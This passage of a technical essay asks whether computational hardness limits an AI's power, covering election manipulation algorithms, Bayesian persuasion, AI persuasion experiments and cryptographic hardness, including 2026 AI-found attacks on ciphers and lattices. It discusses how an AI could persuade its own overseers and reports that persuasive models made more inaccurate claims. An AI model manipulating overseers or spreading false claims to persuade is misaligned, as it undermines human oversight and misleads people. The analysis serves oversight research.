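Theorists call such probabilities *non-negligible* because they shrink no faster than a fixed power of *n* and *q*, but they can still be tiny. With 1,000 voters, four candidates and ε at its largest conceivable value, 1, the first formula gives a minimum probability of about 10⁻³¹ and the second about 3 × 10⁻⁴². If the probability were as low as the second minimum, an agent that tested a billion random lies a second would have to wait about 10²⁵ years, on average, for one to work.

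Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the requirement that the voting rule treat candidates alike, which many real rules violate when they break ties. Their general bound is ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ *n*⁶⁷ *k*¹⁶⁶) for *k* candidates, or about 10⁻³⁴⁰ in the same election. They wanted to show that the probability shrinks only polynomially, and did not try to make the bound tight.

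The true probabilities can be far higher. If each of 1,000 voters picks one of four candidates at random and the candidate with the most votes wins, the top two are close enough for one voter to change the result about 6.5% of the time. Friedgut and colleagues note that under this rule the probability falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, which gives about 0.2% for a million voters. In a real election with a clear favourite, one voter is much less likely to be able to change the result.

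These theorems therefore give no useful estimate for any actual election, but they rule out the kind of safety a cipher has, where each extra digit of the key makes a lucky guess ten times less likely. If preferences are random and the rule is far from the trivial exceptions, adding voters or candidates cannot make manipulable elections exponentially rare. As Friedgut and colleagues point out, it is still possible that only a few voters in each election can efficiently find a lie that benefits them.

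### One extra ballot in a Borda election

Under the *Borda rule*, a ballot that ranks *m* candidates gives *m* − 1 points to the first, *m* − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. One manipulator can easily find the best ballot. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2011) proves that the problem becomes NP-complete with two manipulators. Each must hand out the same fixed set of points, and together they must ensure that no rival's total exceeds their favourite's. In the worst case, this is as hard as finding two orderings of the numbers 1 to *n* whose sums, position by position, match a given list.

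Davies and colleagues give an example with a small election. One honest voter ranks the four candidates C, A, B, D, and the other ranks them B, C, A, D. A coalition wants D to win, and ties go to D. A greedy method fills in the coalition's ballots one at a time, placing D first and the others in order from lowest current score to highest, so that the strongest rival gets the fewest points.

| Ballots counted so far | A | B | C | D |
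|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest ballots | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Greedy: add D, A, B, C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Greedy: add D, A, B, C | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Greedy: add D, C, B, A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The greedy method needs three ballots, but two are enough. If the coalition casts D, B, A, C and D, A, C, B, all four candidates finish on 6 points and D wins the tie. The greedy method doesn't find this solution because it gives A two points on each of its first two ballots, but A can receive only three in total without overtaking D.

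Michael Zuckerman, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved in 2008 that the greedy method needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. If a coalition could win with 500 ballots, it can therefore find in polynomial time a way to win with 501. NP-hardness protects the election only against a coalition that has exactly the minimum number of members and can't recruit anyone else.

Even that protection rarely holds. Davies and colleagues generated 32,502 random elections with up to 128 candidates for which they could compute the true minimum. The greedy method reached it in 75% of them. Their own method reached it in 99% by planning all the ballots together and giving points to the rivals who could still take the most per remaining ballot without overtaking the preferred candidate. Their method did as well when voters tended to copy one another.

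### Where hard elections remain

Random ballots are a poor model of real ones, and asymptotic theorems can leave out enormous constants, as the bounds above do. In *Where are the hard manipulation problems?*, Walsh (2010) therefore argued that researchers should look for hard elections by experiment. Researchers had already found hard 3-SAT formulas this way. The hard random formulas have about 4.26 conditions per variable, the ratio at which large formulas switch abruptly from almost always having a solution to almost never having one.

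Elections have a similar transition, between coalitions too small to matter and coalitions that can elect anyone. If the honest ballots are random and independent, it occurs when the coalition's size is around the square root of the number of voters, or about 1,000 people in an electorate of a million. But Walsh found that the change was gradual, and *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) proves this for a broad class of rules that includes STV. Gradual transitions are more typical of easy problems, so this suggests, but doesn't prove, that manipulation is usually easy to compute. Walsh's direct tests also suggest that it is easy. According to Conitzer and Walsh, a program could often quickly work out how to manipulate STV even with hundreds of candidates.

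Walsh did find hard cases for the *veto rule*, under which each voter votes against one candidate and the one with the fewest votes against wins. If votes carry different weights, as at a shareholders' meeting, manipulation is NP-complete with only three candidates. Suppose honest shareholders have cast 49 votes against A and none against B or C, and a coalition with 100 votes wants A to win. It has to cast exactly 50 against each of B and C. Members with blocks of 34, 30, 20 and 16 votes can do this, because 34 + 16 = 50, but those with blocks of 38, 26, 20 and 16 cannot.

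Splitting a list of numbers into equal halves is a standard NP-complete problem, but it is hard only when there are many numbers and they are very large. Thirty shareholders can be divided in only about a billion ways. The election must also be so close that only an equal or nearly equal split works. If only 40 votes had gone against A, any split from 41–59 to 59–41 would work, and both coalitions could easily find one. Conitzer and Walsh describe the elections in which Walsh found real difficulty as "hung" and rather artificial.

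Missing information may be a better defence. All these algorithms assume that the manipulators know how everyone else will vote. Bartholdi and colleagues chose that assumption deliberately, as the safest one for a defender. A manipulator with only partial information faces a harder computation. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that even when the candidate with the most votes wins, evaluating a lie across every way the unknown preferences could turn out is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. But checking whether a lie would work in at least one of those scenarios takes only polynomial time. A manipulator with a rough idea of the odds can also simulate 10,000 elections and count how often the lie works, which is accurate enough unless success is very unlikely.

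More computing power can't reveal ballots that a manipulator hasn't seen. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, or 30,000 votes in an electorate of a million, so a coalition of 1,000 voters can't tell from it whether their votes will decide the result. Secret ballots help to preserve this limit on information. But some lies need very little information. A voter whose favourite is far behind in the polls can safely vote for whichever of the two leading candidates they prefer, without knowing the exact count.

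A polling institute could also manipulate an election by publishing false scores to steer people who vote strategically. Mousseau, Surugue and Wilczynski prove that finding scores that work is computationally hard, even if the scores have to stay close to the truth. The proof leaves open whether the institute could succeed in practice, so they use probabilistic methods to study that question.

### What a working defence would have to show

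Theorists still classify voting rules by how hard they are to manipulate in the worst case. *Skating System Unveiled* (2025) does this for the system used to judge ballroom dancing competitions, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) applies the approach to leaderboards built from benchmark results. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures the temptation to lie rather than the difficulty of lying well, by comparing what a voter gains by lying with what extra votes would achieve.

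Some voting rules give voters no reason to lie about their preferences. If the options lie along a line, such as possible tax rates, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their ideal, the organiser can choose the median of the voters' stated ideals. Someone who wants a rate below the median can change the result only by claiming to want one above it, which can only raise the chosen rate. Another such rule draws two candidates at random and lets the majority choose between them. The drawback, as Conitzer and Sandholm point out, is that with five candidates, one who would beat every other head to head wins only 40% of the time.

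To rely on hardness as a defence, one would have to show that every fast method fails in nearly all the elections where voters could gain by lying, with realistic preferences and a realistic number of candidates. One would also have to rule out approximate solutions, since a coalition manipulating a Borda election can avoid an NP-hard problem by recruiting one more member. Cryptographers can aim for this kind of hardness because they choose their own problem instances, whereas the instances in an election depend on voters' preferences, which the organiser can't choose.

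Votes must be quick for officials to count, which also helps a manipulator, who can use the same procedure to test one false ballot after another, as Conitzer and Sandholm's program does. They mention a rule that would always be hard to manipulate, which counts a ballot only if it contains the solution to a difficult factoring problem, but honest voters would have to solve the problem too. Even a perfect rule would only stop a manipulator from exploiting how preferences are turned into ballots. The manipulator could still change the preferences themselves by persuading voters.

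## Persuading people: the hardness of the best message and the measured effect

Economists have a standard mathematical model of persuasion, and computer scientists have proved that finding the best message in it can be extremely hard. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much AI systems change people's opinions in conversation.

### A prosecutor who reports everything

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely, so without evidence she acquits everyone. If every investigation revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

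The prosecutor must report the full result of any investigation, but he chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order. His best investigation gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones get this result. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so she calculates that a defendant with a "guilty" result is guilty with probability 30/60. This is just enough to convict, so she convicts 60% of all defendants.

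No other investigation would produce more convictions. Averaged over the possible results, a rational judge's probability of guilt has to equal the 30% she started with. If she convicts a share *c* of defendants and is at least 50% sure each time, then 0.5*c* ≤ 0.3, so *c* is at most 60%. If she had to be 90% sure, the limit would be 0.3/0.9, or one in three. More computing power doesn't raise either limit. The judge gains nothing from the investigation, since she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

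The prosecutor manipulates the judge without deceiving her, because she never holds a false belief about the odds. But the limit holds only because she knows how he selects his evidence. If she mistook a "guilty" result for proof, he could choose an investigation that returned "guilty" for everybody. People listening to a sales pitch seldom know how the seller picked the facts. An overseer who lets an AI's developer design the safety tests is in a position similar to the judge's, and can improve it by choosing the tests or demanding a higher standard of proof.

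### When the best rule is hard to compute

The prosecutor's problem can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic, but the computation grows when the receiver has many options. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, describe an investor choosing between two stocks. Each stock's short-term return is independently low, moderate or high, with equal probability, and the investor wants the highest. The adviser, who can see the returns, wants the investor to hold a stock with a moderate return, because only those do well in the long term.

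The investor buys a moderate stock a third of the time whether the adviser reveals everything or nothing. The adviser's best rule is to recommend the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise to recommend a stock at random. An investor who knows this rule still does slightly better by following it, and buys a moderate stock whenever one is available, which is 5/9 of the time.

A sender can find the best rule with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve in polynomial time. However, the program needs a separate variable for every pairing of a possible state of the world with a recommendation. Two stocks have only nine states, but 100 stocks have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Dughmi and Xu worked out when a sender can avoid listing them all:

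- If the options are independent and all have the same distribution, an algorithm finds the best rule in polynomial time. A simpler one labels each of the *n* options separately, marking it "high" with probability 1/*n*. At least one option gets this label with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which always exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If no payoffs are negative, the sender gets at least that fraction of the best possible payoff.
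- If the options are independent but have different distributions, computing the sender's best expected payoff exactly is #P-hard.
- If the options are related in any way at all, a sender who can draw random samples of the possible states can get within any chosen ε of the best payoff in polynomial time. The receiver must be willing to follow recommendations that are up to ε worse than the alternatives.

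The sampling method also works for options with different distributions, so the #P-hardness protects a receiver only from a perfectly optimised message. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether a sender could make the best recommendations without computing what they are worth. But their guarantee isn't practical as it stands. With 100 stocks, payoffs between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the proof requires about 200 billion samples, though fewer might be enough.

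The receiver must be slightly lenient because of an information limit. Two almost identical distributions can require different rules, and no fixed number of samples is always enough to tell them apart.

Other versions of the problem are harder. *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions* (2021) cites a proof by Castiglioni and colleagues that finding even an approximately best rule is NP-hard when the sender is unsure of the receiver's preferences. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024) proves that when several senders compete for one receiver, approximating one sender's best response is NP-hard. The proof applies to errors as small as 1/*k*⁶, where *k* is the number of states in the problem it starts from. For *k* = 10 this is one millionth, so the theorem doesn't rule out a sender getting within 1% of the best response.

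A real persuader doesn't need the best message, only one that works better than silence or better than a rival's.

### Choosing whom to persuade

A campaign with a limited budget also has to choose its targets. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2015) study a campaign that can win over *k* people directly and relies on them to win over others. In one of their models, each new supporter gets a single chance to convince each contact and succeeds with a known probability. The campaign wants to choose the *k* people who will bring in the most supporters on average.

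Finding them is NP-hard. In a second model, people join once enough of their contacts have joined, but the campaign doesn't know how many each person needs. To be certain of reaching everyone, it must directly win over at least one of every two people who are in contact. Finding the smallest such group is Vertex Cover, the problem of the feuding guests.

A greedy method does well in both models, though it can miss the best choice. It picks the person who would bring in the most supporters, then the person who would add the most to those, and so on. Suppose Ana can convince people 1, 2, 3 and 4, Ben can convince 1, 2 and 5, and Cleo can convince 3, 4 and 6. A campaign that can recruit two of the three should choose Ben and Cleo, who together convince six people. The greedy method picks Ana first and reaches only five, because Ben or Cleo would each add just one person to her four.

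The greedy method reaches at least 63% of the optimum, minus a tiny allowance for estimating the numbers by simulation. To see why, suppose the best *k* recruits would together bring in 1,000 supporters. At least one of them must bring in 1,000/*k* or more alone, so the greedy method's first choice, the best single recruit, does too. By the same reasoning, each further choice closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap. After *k* choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of its original size, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. Guaranteeing more than 63% is NP-hard in the first model. When Kempe and colleagues tried the method on large networks of scientific collaborators, it clearly beat targeting the best-connected people.

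The guarantee assumes that the campaign knows who influences whom and how strongly, that the people it targets always join, that nobody changes their mind later, and that there is no rival campaign. It also assumes that each recruit adds no more to a large group of supporters than to a small one. This last assumption fails if, for example, people join only after two of their friends have. The first recruit may then bring in nobody else, which leaves the greedy method with no basis for choosing. For models general enough to allow this, Kempe and colleagues prove that guaranteeing even a tiny fraction of the optimum is NP-hard.

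Campaigns rarely know these probabilities, and an AI with more computing power would have to collect the same data. If it knew the probabilities, NP-hardness would reduce its reach by at most 37% from the best possible, wherever the assumptions held.

### What made AI conversations persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in final agreement between people the model tried to persuade and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

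The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 points. Conversation worked better than a 200-word message written by the same model, by about three points. The team then measured how much different changes added to the effect:

| Change | Effect before (points) | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, similar size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
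| Choosing the most promising of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times more computing in initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Giving the model personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in *post-training*, the training done after a model has learned from large amounts of text, which shapes how it behaves. The team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a participant's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to change the participant's mind most. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

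Choosing among 12 replies also avoids the hard problem of finding the best possible reply. If the predictions were perfect, the best of 12 random replies would be in the top 10% of the model's possible replies 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²), no matter how many there were.

Factual claims seem to explain much of the models' success. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and that telling models to give information worked better than telling them to use storytelling or appeal to the listener's moral values. But the claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% were rated accurate when the model was told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise. Falsehood itself doesn't seem to have helped, since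 telling one model to invent evidence made it no more persuasive.

The team also estimated the combined effect of the best model, instructions and training at 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. In these conditions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

### Comparisons with human persuaders

Personal data looked more important in an earlier experiment. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4 online (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025). When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, they had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards its view than people who debated a human had of moving towards theirs. If half of those who debated a human had moved, about 65% of those who debated this version of GPT-4 would have.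 Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

This is consistent with the 0.4 points in the table. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without personal information. The experiments in *Science* compared the same models with and without that information, and had far more participants.

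The strongest evidence from 2026 is Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human or AI. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, were given paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

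| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

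The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Whether a comparison is fair therefore depends on the format. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares chatbots with 30–60 second videos of human advocates, so any difference could come from the conversational format as much as from the AI.

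The AI also raised more money. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation 21 pence above the control group's, while fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues say their earlier *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions are less effective at getting people to act.

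Votes may be harder to move than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgements persisted for about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.

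The 2026 study of expert persuaders has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI or a fundraiser about Save the Children also showed no detectable difference when they received another £1 several months later.

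Most of the effect therefore disappears, but not at a constant rate. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, whereas roughly 15% of the AI's effect remained. The 60% and 15% figures come from different studies and models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changes in opinion that last beyond the first few weeks fade slowly.

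### What limits an AI persuader

Computing power seems to be a weak limit on conversations like these, because none of the models searched for an optimal message. But adding more computing brings diminishing returns. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.59 points, raising the effect from 10.6 points to 20 would take almost a millionfold increase. Post-training and better instructions have added more, but combining everything the 2025 study tried raised the effect to only 15.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that figure from models available by May 2025, so later models may exceed it.

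More information about the listener has added little so far. The experiments gave the models facts such as age, party and a short explanation of the person's opinion, which is far less than an assistant could learn over years of daily use. (Predicting one particular person's decisions is a separate problem.)

Attention is probably the tightest limit on mass persuasion. Participants in the 2026 study spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation and were paid for it, whereas most voters don't seek out long political discussions with a chatbot. If a chatbot moves opinions by 13 points but only 1% of voters talk to it, the average opinion shifts by 0.13 points. A written message that moves opinions by 6 points but reaches 10% of voters shifts the average by 0.6 points.

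People can also resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that short warnings before conversations with a persuasive model help. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that models persuade less well when people think they are politically biased. But labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't reduced their effect, and people are bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of an AI or human persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. The judge in the prosecutor example discounts evidence correctly because she knows how the prosecutor selects it, but these participants didn't know how the persuader selected its claims.

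Competing messages may cancel much of the effect outside the laboratory, where people hear from both sides. If every campaign has an equally persuasive AI, none gains much advantage over the others. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that influence could then pass to the companies that build the models, since they decide which positions a model will argue for.

### Whether short experiments mislead

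Short experiments may overstate the effect of AI persuasion because they pay people for their attention, usually present one side and often measure opinions immediately. They may also understate it, because people usually have more than one conversation with an assistant. Suppose each conversation adds 13 points and 40% of the total remains a month later. If the effects simply add up, the total for someone who has one conversation a month will settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next.

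The main open question is whether these small effects add up over repeated conversations. They might shrink as people run out of new arguments to hear, or grow as people come to trust the assistant more. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations with 770 Italians over four sessions, begins to address this, but four sessions are very few compared with years of use. A company could also run millions of conversations at once, which no team of human fundraisers can do, so even small effects on each person would matter if people agreed to take part.

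The attention limit does little to protect an overseer whose job is to read an AI's arguments for its own proposal, because the overseer reads carefully, returns often and may hear only one side. One precaution is to limit how much the AI can write, since this removed its advantage over the coached debaters. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, so the overseer would also need an independent check on its claims.

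## Cryptography: hardness that holds for typical cases

An AI can try to read an encrypted file by persuading someone to hand over the key. If that fails, it has to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers chose for its difficulty. Hardness limits an AI more directly here than in the earlier cases, because an almost correct key is useless and outperforming human codebreakers doesn't help unless the AI finds the key.

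### Why NP-hardness is not enough

When a phone sets up an encrypted connection, it draws a key at random, and an attacker has to solve whichever instance of the problem that key produces. So nearly all instances have to be hard, but NP-hardness guarantees only that some are. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built an encryption system on subset sum, which is NP-complete. The intended reader needed a shortcut to decrypt messages, so every key had a hidden pattern. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to exploit that pattern, which showed that the system's instances were easy even though subset sum in general is NP-complete.

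A cryptographer needs a way to produce hard instances together with their solutions. A *one-way function* does this. It is a function *f* that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time but that no efficient algorithm can reverse on typical inputs. Formally, if *x* is a random string of *n* bits, then for every efficient algorithm *A* the probability

Pr[*f*(*A*(*f*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*)]

is *negligible*, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/*n*^c for every fixed *c*. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate. A laptop multiplies two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no published method lets ordinary computers recover them from the product in any practical time.

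A *pseudorandom generator* *G* stretches a short random seed *s* into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string *r* of the same length. For every efficient test *D*, the difference

|Pr[*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*r*) = 1]|

is negligible. Two people who share a 256-bit seed can use such a generator to produce a gigabyte of key, then encrypt with it as they would with a one-time pad.

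One-way functions exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. A generator that doubles the length of its seed is a one-way function, because only a tiny fraction of the longer strings are possible outputs, and anyone who could recover seeds from outputs could tell those outputs from random strings. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved the harder direction, that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator.

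Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A computer can easily check whether an input to such a function produces a given output, so if P = NP, it could also find such an input efficiently. Proving that one-way functions exist would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

### Why a typical discrete logarithm is as hard as the worst

For some problems, theorists can at least prove that typical instances are as hard as the hardest ones. One example is the *discrete logarithm* problem, which uses a prime *p* and a number *g* whose powers, keeping only the remainder after division by *p*, include every value from 1 to *p* − 1. Computing *h* = *g*^*x* is fast even for enormous *x*, and the problem is to recover *x* from *h*. With *p* = 11 and *g* = 2, the powers are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1, so the discrete logarithm of 9 is 6. For a 600-digit prime, the list of powers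 would be far too long to write out.

Suppose someone has a fast method that works for only 1% of the possible values of *h*. They can use it to solve any instance:

1. Choose a random exponent *r* and multiply *h* by *g*^*r*. The result is *g*^(*x*+*r*), which is equally likely to be any value from 1 to *p* − 1.
2. Run the method on the result. It has a 1% chance of returning the correct logarithm, *y*.
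3. Subtract *r* from *y* to get *x*, going back round by *p* − 1 if the answer is negative. Check it by computing *g*^*x*, and if it is wrong, start again with a new *r*.

This takes 100 attempts on average, and the chance that 500 attempts all fail is below 1%. In the small example, suppose the method can solve only *h* = 3, whose logarithm is 8. To find the logarithm of 9, we try random values of *r* until we reach *r* = 2, which gives 9 × 4 = 36, or a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. The method returns 8, so the logarithm of 9 is 8 − 2 = 6.

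Theorists call this a *random self-reduction*. It means that users needn't worry about drawing an unusually weak key, but also that a method for breaking 1% of the keys can soon break them all. The reduction compares instances only with one another, so it doesn't prove that any of them is hard. It also doesn't carry over from one prime to another. If *p* − 1 has only small factors, for example, an old method solves every instance quickly.

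*Elliptic-curve cryptography*, which protects much of the internet, replaces these numbers with points on a curve, and the same self-reduction works there. On a well-chosen 256-bit curve, the best published attack for ordinary computers takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A billion machines that each did a billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. A million times more computing power would reduce that to ten million years, but adding 40 bits to the key would cancel the gain. A large quantum computer would need far less time using the polynomial-time algorithm for factoring and discrete logarithms that Peter Shor found in 1994, but nobody has yet built one large enough to run it on real keys.

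### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described and named five possible worlds, all consistent with what theorists could prove. He illustrated them with a story in which a teacher wants to set the schoolboy Carl Friedrich Gauss, later a famous mathematician, a question he can't answer. The answer has to be easy to check, so that the teacher can show the class it is right.

| World | What is true there | What the teacher can do |
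|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something as good in practice | Nothing, because Gauss solves every such question |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard only in rare cases | Find a hard question, but only by working about as long as Gauss needs to answer it |
| Pessiland | Typical cases are hard, but there are no one-way functions | Set a hard question without knowing the answer |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but not public-key encryption | Set a hard question and know the answer |
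| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Agree on a secret answer with another pupil, in front of Gauss |

*Public-key encryption* lets people who have never met communicate secretly over a line others can hear. Minicrypt has ciphers and digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, but people have to share a secret key in advance to communicate secretly.

The evidence favours Cryptomania, though it is stronger for one-way functions than for public-key encryption. Cipher designers can scramble data in almost any way they like, and if one design fails they can try another. Public-key systems need a mathematical structure that gives the intended reader a shortcut, and researchers know only a few kinds that seem safe. An attacker can try to exploit the same structure, as Shamir did.

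Fortnow predicted in 2022 that AI would lead to "Optiland", where people get most of the practical benefits of P = NP but keep their cryptography. In November 2026, he asked on the blog Computational Complexity what P = NP would let people do, apart from breaking codes, that they couldn't already do by other means. Codes are the exception because their designers choose problems on which heuristics fail. But designers can test a problem only against attacks that someone has thought of, and in 2026 AI systems began to find new ones.

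### What AI attacked in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview, neither of which affected a system in use. One was on AES, the most widely used cipher for data whose sender and reader share a key. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and the attack works only on versions with fewer. The other was on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. For a small version that HAWK's designers had released as a practice target, the attack reduced the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ steps to about 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, this shortens the time from about 585 years to about five minutes. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys would restore the security but make the scheme less efficient.

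Hundreds of millions of people rely on the two main standards that NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen for *post-quantum cryptography*, which should withstand quantum computers. ML-KEM sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors.

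For example, suppose *a* and *b* are secret whole numbers, and we keep only remainders after division by 17. We learn that 3*a* + 5*b* is about 14 and 6*a* + 2*b* is about 3, each to within 1. If we treat the equations as exact, school algebra gives *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. But the true secret might be *a* = 4 and *b* = 7, which gives 13 and 4, so small errors can lead to a completely different answer. This problem is called *learning with errors* (LWE). The example has two unknowns, while the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that anyone who could solve random instances of LWE could use a quantum computer to solve certain problems approximately on *every* lattice, including the hardest ones.

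Independent coefficients for all the equations would take up a lot of space, so ML-KEM generates each block of 256 × 256 coefficients from just 256 numbers. Each row is a shifted copy of the one before, with some signs changed. Theorists have proved a guarantee like Regev's for structured versions of LWE, but it assumes that worst-case problems on structured lattices are hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that researchers had already weakened one such family, ideal lattices, so much that no expert would choose to rely on them. If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer supports the security of the encryption, though the encryption may still be secure.

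On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found, with machine-checked proofs. The main one gives a quantum algorithm for some structured versions of LWE. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts its running time at

*n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each structured block, *k* is the number of blocks across and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. (CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of cryptographers, several of whom saw the papers in advance.) For a fixed *k* this is quasipolynomial, like the planning algorithms for informative observations, whereas theorists had expected the cost to be far higher.

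CIRG estimates that an attack on even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For ML-KEM, where *n* is 256, the formula gives 256^(log₂ 256), or 2⁶⁴, which is alarmingly low, but it leaves out enormous constants. The more secure versions of the standards also increase *k* and leave *n* at 256, so the attack's advantage for large *n* doesn't apply.

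Scott Aaronson was more pessimistic in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), which he wrote before the paper was out. He concluded that structured LWE could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and warned that people often improve an algorithm's constants. After seeing the paper, he added an update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), noting that the computation required is also exponential in a polynomial of *k*. How much the attack matters for encryption may therefore depend on whether someone can improve this dependence on *k*. CIRG also expects better versions of the attack soon, and says the main question is whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards.

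Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the papers strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG mentions separate, only slightly subexponential attacks for ordinary computers that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. That confidence is reasonable because the standards are as hard to break in practice as before, but there is now less reason to expect that they will stay secure for decades.

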